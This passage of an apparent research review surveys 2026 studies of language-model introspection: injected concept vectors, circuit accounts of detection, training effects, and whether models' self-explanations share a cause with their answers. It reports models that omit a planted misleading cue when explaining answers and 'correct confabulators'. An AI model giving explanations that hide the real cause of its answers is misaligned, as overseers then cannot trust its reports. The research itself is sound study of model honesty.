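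"Apple" seems to be Qwen's default word. With no injection, Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to "name a word". Injection also made Qwen more likely to say that it had a special interest in fruits. If a model read a blurred version of the injected concept, its wrong guesses should be related to that concept, such as "cake" for bread, and it shouldn't give the same answer for hundreds of unrelated concepts.

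The evidence that wrong guesses are unrelated to the injected concept is weaker than it looks, because the grading model was instructed to count related ideas as correct, such as "weather" for lightning. Near misses therefore weren't counted as wrong. The finding that guesses cluster on one default word doesn't depend on this rule, and the low rate of correct identification is more striking given such generous grading.

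Lederman and Mahowald also ran an experiment to separate detection from identification. They replaced the model's original reply to being told about the experiment, "Ok", with the name of the concept, so that the model appeared to have said a word such as "Bread" for no reason. This caused no false claims of injection. On injection trials, it improved identification more than detection at every layer. The largest gains for Qwen were 17.7 percentage points in identification and 11.4 in detection, and for Llama they were 9.3 and 7.8. A model can therefore use earlier text in the conversation to name a concept, but this doesn't show where the name comes from when the text contains no such clue.

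Next, they stopped steering Qwen before it began its reply. Detection hardly changed. For injections in layers 50 to 90, Qwen mentioned the concept much less often, as blind detection predicts if continued steering supplies the name. Mentions did not drop significantly for layers 20 to 40, which include the layers where Qwen's reports of its own injections differed most clearly from its claims about another model. The result therefore gives blind detection the least support in the layers with the strongest evidence of detection.

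The timing of the guesses also has more than one possible explanation. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's replies, while correct ones appeared after about 15 words for injections in layer 20 and 43 words for layer 35. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that Qwen gives its default guess unless the steering has time to override it. But correct guesses would also come later if Qwen needed more steps to retrieve the injected concept.

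### Asking after the steering has ended

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed an opening message and a fixed reply. They stopped the injection before asking about it, so the model was not being steered when it read the question or answered. Because the text of the conversation was also the same with and without injection, the injection could affect the answer only through the stored results of the earlier tokens, which later tokens access through attention.

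At first the model seemed not to detect injected concepts, since injection raised its probability of answering "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then added a document that explained how a transformer could use its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

This makes a "yes" far more informative. With the document, a "yes" was about 50 times as likely after an injection as after none, compared with only 1.5 times without it. Someone who initially thought an injection as likely as not should therefore be 98% confident of one after a "yes" with the document, but only 60% confident without it. These ratios compare an injection with an ordinary run, so they don't show how to interpret a "yes" when something else unusual might have happened.

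Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also tested whether the model could identify the injected concept. They showed it a numbered list of nine concepts in shuffled order and asked which one they had injected. A leftover tendency to say "love" wouldn't by itself produce the right number. They scored the answers in bits. Guessing would give 0, and perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would give log₂ 9 = 3.17. The informative document raised the score from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, and the best of 24 prompts gave 1.66.

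These figures come from layer 62 of 64, where the researchers converted activations directly into probabilities for each answer. The signal weakened in the last layers, so the model carried more information than it would have reported. Performance also varied widely across concepts. With the informative document, the model gave "programming" a probability of 99.7% when that was the injected concept, but it also gave "programming" an average of 43% across all nine injected concepts. For "love" the figures were 38.9% and 4.8%, a larger relative increase. The model almost never chose "cats" or "bread".

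Blind detection can't explain these choices if it means that no information about the concept reaches the answer. A defender could reply that the concept lingers and biases the choice without the model detecting the injection, as someone who has been thinking about love might pick it from any list. Lederman and Mahowald make this objection, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that an anomaly detector and a lingering concept could together explain their results. The prompt that gave 1.66 bits supports this possibility, because yes-or-no detection was at chance under that prompt.

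The results also fit poorly with self-monitoring. When the question falsely described the injection as a change to the model's weights, accuracy with the same document was 84%, compared with 70% for the true description. Whatever the model detected, its answers didn't identify the kind of intervention that had produced it. In Llama 3.3 70B, the document instead lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, mainly because the model then reported an injection in 97% of trials without one.

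### Comparing identification with ordinary steering

If steering alone makes a model name the injected concept, the injected word should appear just as often when the prompt doesn't mention injected thoughts. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested this on models that process images as well as text. They showed each model a plain grey image while steering its answer, and asked it either to name any injected thought or to give the first word that came to mind.

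| Model | Names the concept when asked about thoughts | Names it when asked for any word |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 31.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.3% | 8.7% |

Qwen3-VL-8B's results fit blind detection well. The model reported 61% of concept injections and never claimed one when there was none, but asking about thoughts didn't help it find the right word. Gemma's results fit concept reading better. Under the same injection, it named the concept nearly ten times as often when asked about thoughts as when asked for any word. This comparison is imperfect because a request for any word invites common default words, which could crowd out the injected one. Gemma's ability was also fragile, and its success fell to zero when the prompt asked about the injection before asking what was in the image.

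Gemma often identified an injected concept but misreported its source. When the researchers injected visual concepts at the positions that represent the image, Gemma reported seeing the object in almost half of trials and reported an injected thought in at most 2%. When they injected random vectors at the same positions, it reported an injection in up to 46% of trials. An anomaly detector could produce this pattern if it doesn't treat recognisable objects as anomalous, but a model that reliably monitored where its states came from should have reported both kinds of injection.

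### Strange prompts that models mistake for injections

In Lindsey's experiment, the trials with an injection were the only unusual ones, so the results can't show whether the model detected injections specifically or anything unusual. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials that were unusual for another reason. They told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept, but they didn't inject anything into its activations.

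Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, detecting a fair share of injections and making few false claims on ordinary trials. But they also labelled many of the obsession prompts as injections, which may have been reasonable because their only other option was to say that nothing had happened. The researchers therefore added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama still performed near chance and favoured the answer that its activations had changed, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B, which had largely reproduced Lindsey's result, also failed.

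These results favour anomaly detection over any account in which the models track injections specifically. They are weaker evidence against concept reading. A prompt about an obsession with sushi also activates the concept of sushi in the model, so a model could read the concept correctly and still be wrong about how it got there, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also point out. Lindsey found that Claude models could copy a sentence accurately while also naming an unrelated concept injected as they read it, which shows some ability to distinguish text from injected content, but Singh and colleagues couldn't run their test on those models.

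Singh and colleagues also examined experiments that used no injection. In one, Li Ji-An and colleagues showed a model sentences with labels based on its own activations, then had it label new sentences. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the model's initial representations of the words, before any layer had processed them, and these did as well as the model or better. When they based the labels on an arbitrary direction unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label.

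In the other experiment, models had to predict whether their stored knowledge or a false statement in the prompt had more influence inside them. A classifier that saw only the initial representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored between 0.50 and 0.57 in the four comparisons, while the models scored between 0.42 and 0.54. Neither task therefore requires access to internal states, although the models might still have used such access. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' design avoids this problem because the conversation contains no clue about the injection.

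### Which accounts survive for which models

No single account has won for all models, and a result for one model often fails to carry over to another.

| Model | What the evidence counts against | What remains plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Treating its yes-or-no answers as detection; a yes-push as the explanation of how it locates injections | Anomaly detection |
| Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B | A general yes-push; reliable concept reading | Blind detection, plus a prompt-specific push in at least Qwen |
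| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | A general yes-push; blind detection with no trace of the concept | Concept reading, or anomaly detection with a lingering concept |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Concept reading | Blind detection |
| Gemma 3 27B | Steering as the only source of names; reliable tracking of the source | Concept reading with anomaly detection |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B | Reliable tracking of the source | Anomaly detection |
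| Claude Opus 4.1 | A general yes-push | All the other accounts |

The evidence about Opus 4.1 is weak because Lindsey steered the model throughout its replies, and the steering itself could have produced the concept names. Reversed concept vectors worked about as well as the originals, but the words the model reported, such as "Pennsylvania" and "mirror", had no obvious pattern. This looks like blind detection, though nobody knows what the reversed vectors mean.

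Part of the dispute is about what "introspection" means. Zou and colleagues count anomaly detection as introspection if the report depends on an internal change and doesn't simply translate the injected concept into text. Singh and colleagues reserve the term for a stronger ability, in which a model represents its own states as states. Two researchers could therefore agree on the mechanism in Llama 3.1 70B and still disagree about whether the model introspects.

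### Experiments that would separate the survivors

An experiment that combines two of these designs could distinguish concept reading from a lingering concept. Researchers could inject a concept during an early message, stop, and then show the model a shuffled, numbered list. On half the trials they would ask which concept they had injected, and on the other half for any number from the list. If a lingering concept merely biases the model's choices, the model should choose that concept equally often whichever question it gets. If the model retrieves the concept to answer the question, it should choose that concept more often when asked about the injection.

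A second experiment could test whether a model tracks the source of a concept. Every prompt would mention both sushi and poetry and emphasise one of them, chosen at random. Researchers would then inject one of the two, also chosen at random, and ask the model which one they had injected, so the text would give no clue to the answer. A model that always chose the more active concept would do well when the emphasised and injected concepts were the same, but not when they differed. A model that always chose the concept that was not emphasised would show the reverse pattern. Only a model with some information about the source should beat chance in both cases.

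A failure is informative only if the test can detect the ability in a model that has it. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) therefore included a model that other researchers had trained to report steering. That model's responses to new injections differed from its responses in ordinary runs by more than five standard deviations, so the test could detect a strong ability.

Even if the second experiment succeeded, it wouldn't establish that the model monitors itself. Singh and colleagues describe a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector exceeds a certain length. If injections make vectors longer, the rule will give accurate reports without representing the model's state as a state. Researchers could test for this rule by lengthening vectors without an injection and by making injections that leave the length unchanged. Singh and colleagues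 would also look for signs that the model uses the signal elsewhere, for example by hedging its other answers when its processing has been abnormal.

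## Two circuit accounts of the same reports

Anomaly detection, concept reading and the other accounts of injected concepts describe what a model does but don't specify which of its parts do it. In 2026, two teams traced circuits for these reports and identified different parts. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (March), Macar, Yang and colleagues attributed detection mainly to MLP features in Gemma 3 27B. In September, Zou and colleagues attributed it to attention heads in three smaller models. Both teams call their deciding components gates, but that doesn't mean they found the same mechanism.

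### A default "no" in Gemma 3 27B

Macar and colleagues added concept vectors at layer 37 of 62 in Gemma and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Gemma reported one in 38.2% of trials, but the rate depended heavily on the concept. It detected "garlic" every time and "trees" 97% of the time, but never "silk" or "mirrors". It made no false claims in control trials numbered 1 to 10 in the prompt. Some higher trial numbers did cause false claims, and "Trial 30" reliably led the model to report a thought about apples.

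The researchers then replaced the output of one MLP or attention layer at a time with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing the output of the layer 45 MLP lowered detection the most, from 39.0% to 24.2%. That MLP was also the only component that significantly raised detection when they copied its output from an injected run into an ordinary one.

They used transcoders to find out what the MLPs were computing. A transcoder is a separate network trained to produce the same output as one MLP layer from the same input, but through a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The transcoders for Gemma have about 262,000 features per layer. Each feature responds to one direction in the layer's input and adds another direction to the output.

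The real MLP kept running during these experiments, and the researchers only adjusted its output. If a feature's current activation is *F*, its target activation is *T* and the direction it adds is *w*, the adjustment is

(*T* − *F*) × *w*

If a feature has an activation of 5 in an ordinary run and 2 in an injected run, adding 3*w* restores its ordinary contribution. The transcoder's overall errors therefore don't enter the model, although the result depends on how well its features describe the MLP.

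Macar and colleagues found two kinds of feature:

- Gates push the answer towards "no". They are most active in ordinary runs, and injections suppress them. Many also respond to ordinary text just before the word "no", as in "can't say no".
- Evidence carriers become more active as an injection gets stronger, and they suppress the gates. Some respond to a particular subject, such as geological terms when the concept is granite. Others respond to general features of text, such as exclamations.

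| Run | Features changed | Detection before | Detection after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected | 200 gates, reset to ordinary values | 39.5% | 10.1% |
| Ordinary | Gates, set to injected values | 0% | up to 25.1% |
| Injected | About 441,000 carriers, reset to ordinary values | 38.6% | 13.8% |
| Ordinary | Carriers, set to injected values | 0% | about 10.5% |

The researchers call these resets ablations, which is confusing for the gates. An injection suppresses the gates, so resetting them switches them back on.

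Some of the gates' effect was guaranteed, because the researchers chose features that push towards "no". But injections might not have suppressed these features, and 200 of them might not have accounted for most of the detection. The 200 features that push hardest towards "yes" had no measurable effect. The evidence for the carriers is weaker, since copying all of them into an ordinary run produced few reports. But resetting the carriers roughly doubled the activation of the most important gate, while resetting features with weak connections to that gate changed little.

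The gates mostly control whether Gemma reports an injection and have less effect on which concept it names. When the researchers started Gemma's reply with a claim of detection and let it fill in the concept, Gemma named the right one 57.7% of the time. After they reset the gates, it still did so 46.2% of the time.

### Why a single direction is not enough

A much simpler account is that some concept vectors happen to point along a direction *w* that makes the model output "yes". On this account, the model reports an injection *v* whenever *w* · *v* exceeds a threshold, which must be positive because the model outputs "no" when *v* is zero.

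This account predicts that the model cannot detect both of two opposite injections. If *A* and *B* are concept vectors, injecting *A* − *B* and then *B* − *A* gives values of *w* · *v* that are equal in size but opposite in sign, so at most one can exceed a positive threshold. Macar and colleagues tested 1,000 pairs of concepts that Gemma detected fairly often. Both injections triggered detection in 23.3% of these pairs, which refutes the account. For pairs of concepts that Gemma rarely detected, the figure was 3.2%.

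Another experiment counts against a version of the single-direction account in which the model responds to the size of *w* · *v* and ignores its sign. The researchers took the direction *d* between the average detected concept and the average undetected one, and split each vector into its part along *d* and the remainder. They then replaced one part with the corresponding part of a concept from the other group. If only the part along *d* mattered, swapping it should exchange the two groups' detection rates, and swapping the remainder should do nothing.

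| Concept group | Part swapped | Detection before | Prediction if only *d* matters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | Along *d* | 66.1% | about 9% | 39.0% |
| Detected | Remainder | 66.1% | about 66% | 44.4% |
| Undetected | Along *d* | 8.8% | about 66% | 34.2% |
| Undetected | Remainder | 8.8% | about 9% | 32.8% |

Both parts mattered about equally. The swaps test only this choice of *d*, but a direction the researchers fitted to predict detection rates also did not explain everything.

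The circuit can explain why opposite injections both work. Let *x* be the strength of an injection along some direction, and suppose one carrier is active when *x* is positive and another when it is negative. A gate that starts at 10 and loses 2 for each unit of either carrier has an activation of

10 − 2 × max(0, *x*) − 2 × max(0, −*x*)

This gives 10 when *x* is 0, and 4 when *x* is either 3 or −3. The real gates also fall as *x* moves away from 0 in either direction. A gate that read *x* directly would fall in one direction and rise in the other, so the real gates need something like the carriers before them.

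### What training contributes

Before the training that turns it into an assistant, Gemma claimed an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues tested copies of OLMo 3.1 32B from each stage of its training to find out when the ability to tell the difference appears. It appeared with preference training, which shows a model pairs of replies and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. The researchers also ran their own versions of this training.

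| Last stage of OLMo's training | Detection rate minus false positive rate |
|---|---|
| Official: imitating example replies | −11.5 points |
| Official: preference training | +9.8 points |
| Researchers' preference training | +14.4 points |
| Same data, imitating the better replies only | −13.5 points |
| Same data, with better and worse shuffled | +0.6 points |
| Same data, with better and worse reversed | −21.8 points |

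The subject of the training data hardly mattered. Pairs about mathematics or code alone were enough, so OLMo didn't need examples of introspective answers. Preference training may teach a model not to agree with unsupported claims, so that it reliably answers "no" unless an injection changes its answer. But this can't fully explain Gemma's results. When the researchers gave its original version similar training, the difference reached only 4.6 points, compared with 38.2 for the official assistant.

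Training also teaches models to refuse some requests and to deny having thoughts. Macar and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusal from Gemma's activations and injected concepts at half the usual strength. The detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the false positive rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. The model was much better overall at distinguishing trials with an injection from trials without one, but a "yes" became weaker evidence because some were now false. If an injection is as likely as not beforehand, its probability after a "yes" is now about 90%. Its probability after a "no" is 28%, down from 47% before the change.

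The gates behaved much the same after this change, so they are not simply part of the refusal mechanism. Gemma seems to have at least two separate obstacles to saying "yes".

### Gate heads and router heads

In Zou and colleagues' ten-token task, the model gives the label of the altered token or answers "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't infer the injection from its own earlier words. They tried digits, letters and number words as labels, each in order and shuffled. Results varied widely between these label sets, which the averages don't show. Gemma 3 12B found the right token 84% of the time with digits in order, but only 39% of the time with shuffled number words. With shuffled digits, Llama 3.1 8B answered "none" to 4 of 30 ordinary prompts.

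Random vectors, which the models failed to locate, also produced no more claims of a change than ordinary runs did. When the researchers replaced one of the ten words with the concept's name and injected nothing, the models picked that position at most 11% of the time, so an out-of-place word isn't enough to produce the reports.

To find the attention heads that determine whether a model reports a change, the researchers trained a procedure to select 32 heads from the middle layers. They trained one selection to suppress reports when the heads' outputs came from an ordinary run, and another to produce reports when the outputs came from an injected run. They tested both selections on new concepts and new tokens.

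| | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected run: finds the right token | 54.5% | 44.3% | 65.9% |
| Injected run: answers "none" | 37.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| Injected run, gate heads reset: answers "none" | 81.5% | 60.7% | 80.7% |
| Ordinary run: answers "none" | 89.4% | 62.8% | 87.8% |
| Ordinary run, gate heads set to injected values: answers "none" | 58.2% | 30.7% | 37.4% |

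Resetting these gate heads mostly restored the models' ordinary behaviour. The gate heads make up only 3% to 4% of each model's heads, and resetting random sets of 32 heads from the same layers had smaller effects.

One or two router heads in a later layer help select the position. After an injection, they attend more to the token just after the altered one. When the researchers redirected this attention to a different candidate, Qwen named the new position in 63% of trials, Llama in 70%, and Gemma in 36%. Gemma still named the original position in 28%.

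Crossed patching tested the two groups of heads together. The researchers started with an ordinary run, then replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from an injection at one position, such as the third token, and the router heads' outputs with those from an injection at another, such as the eighth.

| Answer | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position from the router heads' run | 38% | 38% | 40% |
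| Position from the gate heads' run | 3% | 3% | 5% |
| One of the other eight positions | 9% | 33% | 16% |
| "None" | 50% | 26% | 39% |

When a model named one of the two positions, it was nearly always the one indicated by the router heads. But in a third of trials, Llama named a position that neither run had altered, so the two groups of heads explain its choices less well. When the researchers supplied the router heads' location but reset the gate heads, the models mostly answered "none". The router heads also had some effect on whether a model reported anything, so the two groups' roles aren't fully separate.

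### Whether the two accounts compete

| | Macar and colleagues | Zou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Components | MLP features, found with transcoders | The model's own attention heads |
| Main models | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B |
| Layer of injection | Middle of the network | First or fourth layer |
| Concepts | 500, whether or not Gemma detected them | The 300 that each model located best |
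| Question | Is there an injected thought, and what is it about? | Which of ten tokens changed, if any? |
| Scoring | A language model judged the whole reply | Highest-scoring label at the first token |

The two accounts report different results about attention, but they can both be true. Macar and colleagues found that removing any one attention layer had little effect on detection, and that no single head they examined helped to predict which concepts Gemma would detect. Zou and colleagues found a large effect when they changed 32 heads at once across several layers. If many heads carry the same signal, removing a few will have little effect.

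The location of the injection may matter more. Zou and colleagues altered a token well before the answer, so attention had to carry the signal forward. In Lindsey's original procedure, the vector is also present where the answer begins. If that was true for Gemma 3 27B, its MLPs could respond to the injection without attention carrying the signal from an earlier token.

Zou and colleagues object that transcoders only approximate a model and that a judge can misread replies. The first objection partly applies to the labels on particular features, but the finding about the MLP in layer 45 didn't depend on a transcoder. The second applies more to subtle replies than to a plain "yes" or "no". Their own study has the larger gap for this comparison because they didn't examine the MLPs.

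Across the studies, the size of a disturbance doesn't explain which concepts a model reports. Macar and colleagues found only a weak, negative correlation between a vector's length and its detection rate. In the smaller models, concepts that were easy to locate changed the gate heads' keys only 1.1 to 1.2 times as much as difficult ones. But the heads' queries matched the changes from the easy concepts better, so the attention score at the right place changed 1.8 to 5.3 times as much.

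On present evidence, the two accounts are compatible. Zou and colleagues mainly explain how information about a change at one token reaches the answer, and Macar and colleagues explain what normally makes the answer "no". They could be describing two stages of one mechanism. The gate heads in Gemma 3 12B are about 45% to 60% of the way through the network, while the MLP gates in Gemma 3 27B begin about 73% of the way through, so the heads come early enough to control such gates. But these are different models, and nobody has found both sets of gates in one model. The accounts would become rivals if, according to each, its own gates decided the same report without the other's.

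Neither circuit establishes whether the reports are introspective. Singh and colleagues see no reason to call a report introspective if the circuit behind it works like the feature detectors behind other behaviour. The MLP gates also respond to "no" in ordinary text, so they may have a general role in producing negative answers. Researchers could test this by suppressing Gemma's gates while asking it unrelated questions whose answer is "no". A reader commenting on the LessWrong summary of *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* described a similar arrangement for refusals in Qwen3-8B, where one attention head acts as a gate for several later ones.

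### An experiment on one model

Gemma 3 27B is a good model for comparing the accounts, because it has transcoders and researchers have already located its MLP gates.

1. Give Gemma the ten-token task and check that it can do it.
2. Use one set of concepts to find 32 gate heads, and to find the MLP features that push towards "none" and become less active after an injection. Check whether these features include the gates that Macar and colleagues found.
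3. Inject new concepts, then reset the gate heads and MLP gates separately at the last token of the prompt. In one condition, reset the heads while holding the MLP gates at their suppressed values.
4. Reset the heads again, but leave the MLP gates free to respond, and measure their activations.
5. Repeat everything with random heads and features from the same layers.

| Gate heads | MLP gates | Heads decide without the MLP gates | MLP gates decide without the heads | Heads control the MLP gates |
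|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | Held at suppressed values | "None" | Reports a change | Reports a change |
| Unchanged | Reset | Reports a change | "None" | "None" |
| Reset | Free to respond | "None" | Reports a change, gates stay suppressed | "None", gates become active again |

The top row would separate the two accounts if each is taken as a complete explanation. The account based on heads predicts "none" because the heads no longer signal a change, while the account based on MLP features predicts a report because the gates that produce the default answer are still off. The bottom row would show whether the two sets of gates form a chain. If they contribute independently, resetting either should remove some of the reports, and resetting both should remove more.

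Researchers should then repeat the test with the injection at the last token of the prompt, asking the model only whether anything has changed. If the gate heads matter for an injection at an earlier token but not for this one, they carry the signal. If they matter equally for both, they are probably part of the decision.

The results in the top row would need careful interpretation, because holding the MLP gates down while resetting the heads could put Gemma in a state that never occurs normally, and an odd answer might reflect only that. Changing the activations gradually would help, since a real dependence should change the reports gradually or at least consistently.

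Nobody appears to have run this experiment. The closest work is *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which trained small models to report the activation of a single neuron at an earlier token. The largest changes from training were in the MLP in the neuron's layer and the attention one layer later. This suggests that the MLP prepares the signal and attention carries it to the answer, so MLPs and attention heads can be parts of one reporting circuit.

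Tang and colleagues also found attention heads that focus on the relevant token when the neuron's value is forced far above or far below normal. They compare these heads to the MLP gates in Gemma, which become less active in response to injections in either direction. The resemblance makes a shared mechanism more plausible, but their models were specially trained for the task, and they did not test whether the heads control any MLP gates. Such heads were also more common among those that mattered most for reporting forced values than among those that mattered most for reporting natural ones. A circuit found by injecting concepts may therefore be only part of what a model uses to report its ordinary states.

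## Whether the report and the behaviour share a cause

Unlike a report of an injected concept, a model's explanation of its answer comes from a further computation that runs after the answer is printed and can use it as input. If the model makes up a plausible explanation from the printed answer, a mechanistic account that correctly predicts this explanation has passed a test of how the model explains itself, but not of how it reached the answer.

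### Two causal structures

An internal state *M* leads the model to an answer *A*, and the model later gives a report *R*. If the report and the behaviour share a cause, *M* affects *A* and also affects *R* by a route that doesn't pass through *A*. If the model reconstructs its report, *M* produces *A*, and then *A* and the prompt together produce *R*.

A model's report can be accurate whether or not it shares a cause with the behaviour. Suppose a model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, answers 8, and then says it was thinking of a spider. It may have based that report on the same internal representation of a spider that led to its answer, or it may have worked out "spider" again from the question.

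The difference matters when researchers score rival accounts of *M*. An account *H* gives the answer and the report together a probability of

*P*(*A*, *R* | *H*) = *P*(*A* | *H*) × *P*(*R* | *A*, *H*)

In the chain, the report depends only on the prompt and the answer, so rival accounts of *M* assign the same probability to the report once the prompt and answer are known. Suppose one account gives the observed answer a probability of 0.8, its rival gives it 0.2, and the model offers its usual explanation for that answer 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 without the report and 0.76 / 0.19 = 4 with it. The report can change the ratio only if it depends on *M* in some way that the answer doesn't already reveal.

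To tell the structures apart, researchers have to alter the model's internal state and its printed answer independently. Changing the prompt isn't enough. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the example of a model that judges Jordan, who stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. The researchers then add a word, so that Jordan "secretly" stayed late. If the judgement changes, a faithful explanation should reflect the word's effect. But the word is in the prompt both when the model judges and when it explains, so the two computations could respond to it separately.

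| Change made before the model explains itself | Shared cause | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Alter the internal state, keep the printed answer | Report changes to match the new state | Report stays the same |
| Keep the internal state, alter the printed answer | Report still describes the original state | Report justifies the new answer |

A model might do some of each. In either structure, the prompt helps cause both the answer and the report, so a shared cause matters only if it lies in the part of the computation that the rival accounts disagree about.

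### A known cause that explanations leave out

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, studied a case in which the main cause of an answer was known. Each multiple-choice question came with the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always wrong. Across 2,116 questions, this cue raised the rate at which three models chose X by 64 to 68 percentage points, from a baseline of about 22%. For a fourth model, Llama 3.2 1B, the increase was about 30 points.

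The prompt then gave X as the model's answer and continued "Why did you choose (X)? Because". Three of the four models credited the expert in at most 1.8% of their explanations. Qwen3-8B did so in 6.4%, and it mentioned the expert more often when it had resisted the cue (16.7%) than when it had followed it (3.1%).

These omissions are compatible with both causal structures. The computation behind the explanation may never use the cue, or the cue may influence its wording without appearing in it. Eftekharizadeh therefore looked inside the models for three kinds of evidence that researchers often accept, and gave each a specificity control, which is a matched intervention that lacks the variable under test. Only the difference between the two effects counts:

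specificity = effect of the real intervention − effect of the control

| Apparent evidence | Other possible reason | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few components account for most of the cue's effect on the explanation | They matter for producing any text | Random components of the same kind from the same layers | Top components had 1.85 times the effect of random ones, below the required 2.0 |
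| Patching activations from the answering run into the explaining run changes the explanation | Any foreign activation would change it | Activations from a run in which the cue named a different option | Effect of 0.194 with the original cue and 0.189 with the other |
| A direction in the activations shows which option the cue named | The model stores this information without using it | A direction fitted after scrambling the cue labels | At best, the scrambled direction had 61% to 76% of the real one's effect |

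In earlier work with a different cue, the same procedure found 24 components, out of 476, that recovered 91% of the cue's effect on the answer itself. Its failure to find important components here was therefore not simply a failure of the method.

The patching experiment is the clearest example of why the controls matter. Activations from a run with a different cue had nearly the same effect as those from a run with the original cue, so almost all of the effect must have come from the disturbance caused by patching. Without that control, a researcher would have reported that the model carries its reasons from the answer into the explanation. In a further comparison, with a neutral sentence of the same length in place of the cue, the cue-dependent part of the effect was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022.

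For the third kind of evidence, Eftekharizadeh fitted directions that explained 94% to 97% of the variation between paired cues on new questions. Eftekharizadeh then either erased each direction from the activation at the end of the question or replaced the activation's value along that direction with the value from a run with a different cue. An effect of 100% would mean that the edit changed the probabilities of the explanation's next word as much as changing the cue in the prompt did.

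The largest effect, in Llama 3.2 3B, was 0.28%. It clearly exceeded the effect of random directions drawn to resemble the model's activations, so a researcher who used only that control would have accepted it. But the scrambled direction, which contained no information about which option the cue had named, reproduced about 70% of the effect with edits of similar size, leaving roughly 0.08% for the cue. The result therefore failed the rule fixed in advance, which required the control's share to be confidently below half. Qwen3-1.7B showed no measurable effect, and the effect in Qwen3-8B was about 0.01%.

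### One partial pass

Llama 3.2 1B met the standard when Eftekharizadeh replaced the cue's value, but the effect was only 0.047% of the natural effect. The edits along the cue direction were about three times as large as those along the scrambled direction and about twelve times as large as those along the random direction, and a larger edit could have a larger effect whatever the direction represents. When Eftekharizadeh erased the direction instead, the edits were similar in size and the effect disappeared.

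Another reason for doubt applies to all four models. The printed answer always stayed at X, so changing the cue to name another option also made the expert disagree with the answer instead of agreeing with it. The explanation might respond to the disagreement and not to which option the cue names.

Eftekharizadeh concludes from the failures only that causal access is "not established". Each edit changed one direction, at one position, in the layer where the cue was easiest to decode. In Llama 3.2 3B this was layer 2, where activations still closely reflect the text. The model could carry the information in a later layer, across several positions or in a form that no single direction captures. The expert's sentence also remains in the prompt, so attention could reach it without using the edited position. The edits were measured against the cue's natural effect on the explanation, which implies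 that the cue has some influence there. Nobody has shown whether any of that influence passes through the state that produced the answer.

The test also disadvantaged the shared-cause view by including questions on which the model had resisted the expert. On those questions, the model had to justify an answer it hadn't chosen, so it could report no state that had led it to choose that answer.

### Accurate reports from training on decisions

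Atkinson and colleagues looked for a shared cause in a model whose reports were accurate. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose products for 100 fictional characters with hidden preferences, but never trained it to describe those preferences. It learned to choose well long before it could report the preferences accurately.

| Training step | Choices match the hidden preferences | Reports match the preferences behind the choices |
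|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Smaller Qwen3 models eventually chose about as well but didn't learn to report accurately. In the 4B and 8B models, the correlation between reports and choices became negative, which the researchers can't explain.

The researchers removed what successive layers of the 32B model had learned, to find where it stored the preferences. At step 3,000, these removals affected the model's choices and reports five or six layers earlier than at step 1,000. The researchers suggest that a model can report a preference only if it stores the preference in a layer early enough for its existing mechanisms for putting things into words to use it.

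The researchers tested this idea on Qwen3-14B, which normally learned to choose according to its preferences without learning to report them. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, its reports became much more accurate. This is better evidence than the comparison between steps 1,000 and 3,000, because here they controlled where the model could store the preferences.

Next, the researchers took the model at each of the two steps and trained small sets of extra weights, called adapters, on choices for new characters. This gave 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, but only one model in each pair reported accurately. For each adapter, they estimated how much each part contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two patterns. The similarity averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, where 1 means identical patterns and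 0 means unrelated ones. Contributions to reporting peaked at layer 38 of 64 in both groups. Contributions to choosing also peaked at layer 38 in the accurate models, but at layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

These scores only estimate causal effects, so Atkinson and colleagues also intervened. They switched on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task and measured how well those parts restored the other task. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

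The method distinguishes groups better than individual models, because the two groups' scores overlap. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which gives true reports without basing them on the preferences that drive its choices. The comparison is also limited because every accurate model was built on step 3,000 and every inaccurate one on step 1,000. The 32 pairs are therefore good evidence of a difference between those two steps, but some of that difference could come from the extra training rather than accurate reporting.

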